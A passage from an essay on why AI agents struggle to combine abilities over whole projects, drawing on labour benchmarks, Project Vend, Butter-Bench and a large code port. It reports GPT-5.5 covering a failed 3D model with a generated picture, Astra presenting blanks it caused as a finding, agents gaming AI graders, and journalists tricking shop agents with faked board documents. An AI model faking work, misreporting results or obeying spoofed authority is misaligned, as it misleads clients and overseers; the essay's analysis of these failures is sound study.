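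Scale Labs also sorted the failures by type, but only for the agents tested at launch. The work was of poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects and incomplete in 35.7%. Files were corrupt, empty or in the wrong format in 17.6%, and parts of the work contradicted each other in 14.8%. Some projects failed in more than one way. Only the contradictions, such as a house whose design changes from one view to the next, are clearly failures to combine abilities. A childish drawing may just mean that the agent draws badly. The low scores therefore reflect weak individual skills as well as trouble combining them.

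One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an agent can hide a failure to combine its abilities. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The pictures should have come from a 3D model of the room, but the one GPT-5.5 built was crude and misshapen, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A client who looked only at the picture wouldn't learn of the problem until a builder opened the 3D file.

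An AI judge would probably miss this too. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate. On newer models, the judge's pass rates were much higher than the human evaluators', at 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The Center thinks the judge fails for the same reason as the AI workers, because judging properly also requires operating professional software. This weakens the hope that better automatic graders will let developers train agents on whole projects, since reinforcement learning will produce more faked pictures if the grader accepts them.

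On the Remote Labor Index, success rates are flat or rise slightly with the time that a person needed for the project, whereas METR found that success on software tasks falls as the tasks get longer. The agents still fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work seems to matter more than the amount, which is hard to explain if small errors adding up were the main problem.

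### Partial credit and finished work

Scores look much better when testers give credit for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The best agent at the time fully completed 20.6% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6%, but this is a partial score, which includes credit for correct steps in unfinished tasks, and it covers only the tasks that work offline.

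An agent with an average partial score of 72.6% might have completed 72.6% of the tasks perfectly and achieved nothing on the others, or completed 72.6% of every task and finished none. We therefore can't tell from these two numbers whether Astra finishes twice as many tasks as the June record-holder or about the same number. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. That result has the same limitation because it also includes partial credit.

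Partial credit is useful for tracking progress and for a manager who plans to finish the job herself, but it is misleading when the work has to be complete, as with the client dinner.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from the jobs of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it.

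One of Astra's mistakes is a clear failure to connect two parts of a job. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra knew the limit it had set, but didn't use that information to explain the blanks when interpreting the results. A tired researcher could make the same mistake, though a colleague would probably ask her about the blanks.

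In the Epoch trial, Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So one part of a job can go from useless to dependable quite suddenly. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported on newer models, and none of the six she tested met the employee standard.

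The newest models may not need more intelligence. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on other users' complaints. If he is right, this behavior may be a side effect of training with automatic graders like the one that misjudged the bathroom.

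### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions, unlike an agent whose freelance project ends when it hands over its files. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, which they called Claudius, could search the web, set prices, keep notes, message customers and pay people to restock the shelves.

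Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and turned down orders for harmful goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop started with $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800.

Claudius's staff discount is the best example of poor integration. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed that an employee discount made little sense and announced a plan to end it, but within days it was offering discounts again. It could analyse its pricing and set prices, but the analysis had no lasting effect on the prices.

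In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers and of what it had paid for stock, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop now had few weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to these procedures, which it compared to bureaucracy. In effect, the harness now supplied the purchase price from the stock records where Claudius would need it. But the model had changed as well, so nobody can say how much the procedures achieved alone.

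Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer generously, Seymour agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Both agents ran on the same model, so the manager tended to share the shopkeeper's weaknesses. The critic in the Remote Labor Index had a better defined job because it could open the files and compare them with a brief, while Seymour had no written standard for how generous a shop should be.

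Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later tested a version of the shop in their newsroom. They persuaded the agents to give the stock away, partly by faking documents about a decision by the company's board, and the shop lost more than $1,000. An agent reads its instructions, records and customers' messages in one context window. This makes them easy to combine, but it also makes it easy for a customer to pass off a message as an order from management, whereas an employee would know which messages came from her boss.

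More recent models plan a business much better. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick describes telling Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than twenty minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would alert equipment salespeople to park and water projects before the bidding opened. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments for the first issue. Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. But Claudius had also been good at finding things, and it lost money in its dealings with customers, a problem Fable's business hadn't yet faced.

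### Fetching the butter

Andon Labs tested the physical side of the problem in Butter-Bench (2025), in which a model directs a robot vacuum cleaner around an office. The robot has to find the right package, notice if the person who ordered the butter has moved, deliver the butter, and wait until somebody confirms that they have taken it. The model gives commands such as "go to this point" or "take a picture" rather than controlling the wheels, so clumsiness can't explain its failures.

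The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. People who directed the same robot averaged 95%, losing points mainly because they didn't always wait for the confirmation. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google trained specially for robots, did worse than the general model. The models mostly had trouble planning multi-stage routes and understanding the people around them. The models are all at least a year old now, but the comparison with people is still unusually fair because both used the same controls.

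Current robot results are mixed and hard to compare. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but a factory can put the same parts in the same trays every day, and few kitchens are that orderly. In a video from Anthropic, robots controlled by Fable 5.2 unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, but a company chooses what its videos show. Two other results come from simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's humanoid got no laundry into the washing machine, and the winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with fifty household chores, scored about 26% even with partial credit.

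None of this is good evidence that a robot can run an ordinary home unsupervised, though RoboDojo's sharp rise suggests that could soon change. A fair test would leave the robot for weeks in homes it had never been in. For comparison, a person also new to those homes would do the same chores by operating the same robot.

### Where firms keep a person involved

Companies that use agents have mostly avoided depending on full integration. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied twenty deployments in detail for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). They found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the results. Developers named reliability as their biggest challenge.

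A short run limits the damage from a lost fact. If the assistant stops after booking the restaurant and shows its manager a draft of the invitation, she can correct the address in five seconds. The abilities are still joined, but a person provides one of the connections.

The 68% figure doesn't measure how long agents could run, since some tasks need only a few steps and a bank might require an employee's approval however good the agent was. The survey also predates the models of 2026, and its respondents may not be typical of people who use agents. But it does show that in 2025 an agent could be useful enough to sell without the kind of integration it would need to replace an employee.

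### Half a million lines in eleven days

In 2026, by contrast, AI agents working under a single engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. At one line per second for eight hours a day, the engineer would have needed almost nineteen days just to read those lines, so he must have relied heavily on something other than reading the code himself.

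Part of the explanation is that the old program was an exact specification. To learn what Bun should do with a badly formed web address, an agent could read the old code or run it. It didn't need to know the reason for an odd piece of behaviour, because the new version only had to reproduce it. Shaw complains that the reasons for a design are often missing from the records. That hardly matters in a port, but it matters a great deal to anyone who has to decide what the program should do next.

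Tests were at least as important. Most of Bun's tests are JavaScript programs, which don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could run the same tests on the new version. A lost fact usually caused a failure that an agent could trace. The old code also came in separate files, so many agents could work at once. An error in one agent's work would show up when the parts had to run together, whereas the client dinner has no such check.

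But Bun's code and most of its tests had existed for years, and the agents of 2023 couldn't have ported it. GPT-4 often kept repeating an action that had already failed, and an agent that does this can't make use of a thousand error messages. The specification and tests made the project possible for a good enough model, but the model had only recently become good enough. Researchers could measure these contributions separately by giving the same agents another port with half of the tests hidden, and giving an older model the same port with every test visible. The hidden tests would also show how much the agents had merely satisfied the tests they could see. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed every automatic test.

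A newer example shows that a large software project doesn't need one of the three ingredients, old code to translate. Hindustan Times reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and login screen. However, the model had probably trained on a good deal of guidance, since there are many textbooks on operating systems and several operating systems have public code. The standard of success was also lower. A prototype mainly has to work when its makers demonstrate it, but a new version of Bun has to run the programs that people already run on the old one.
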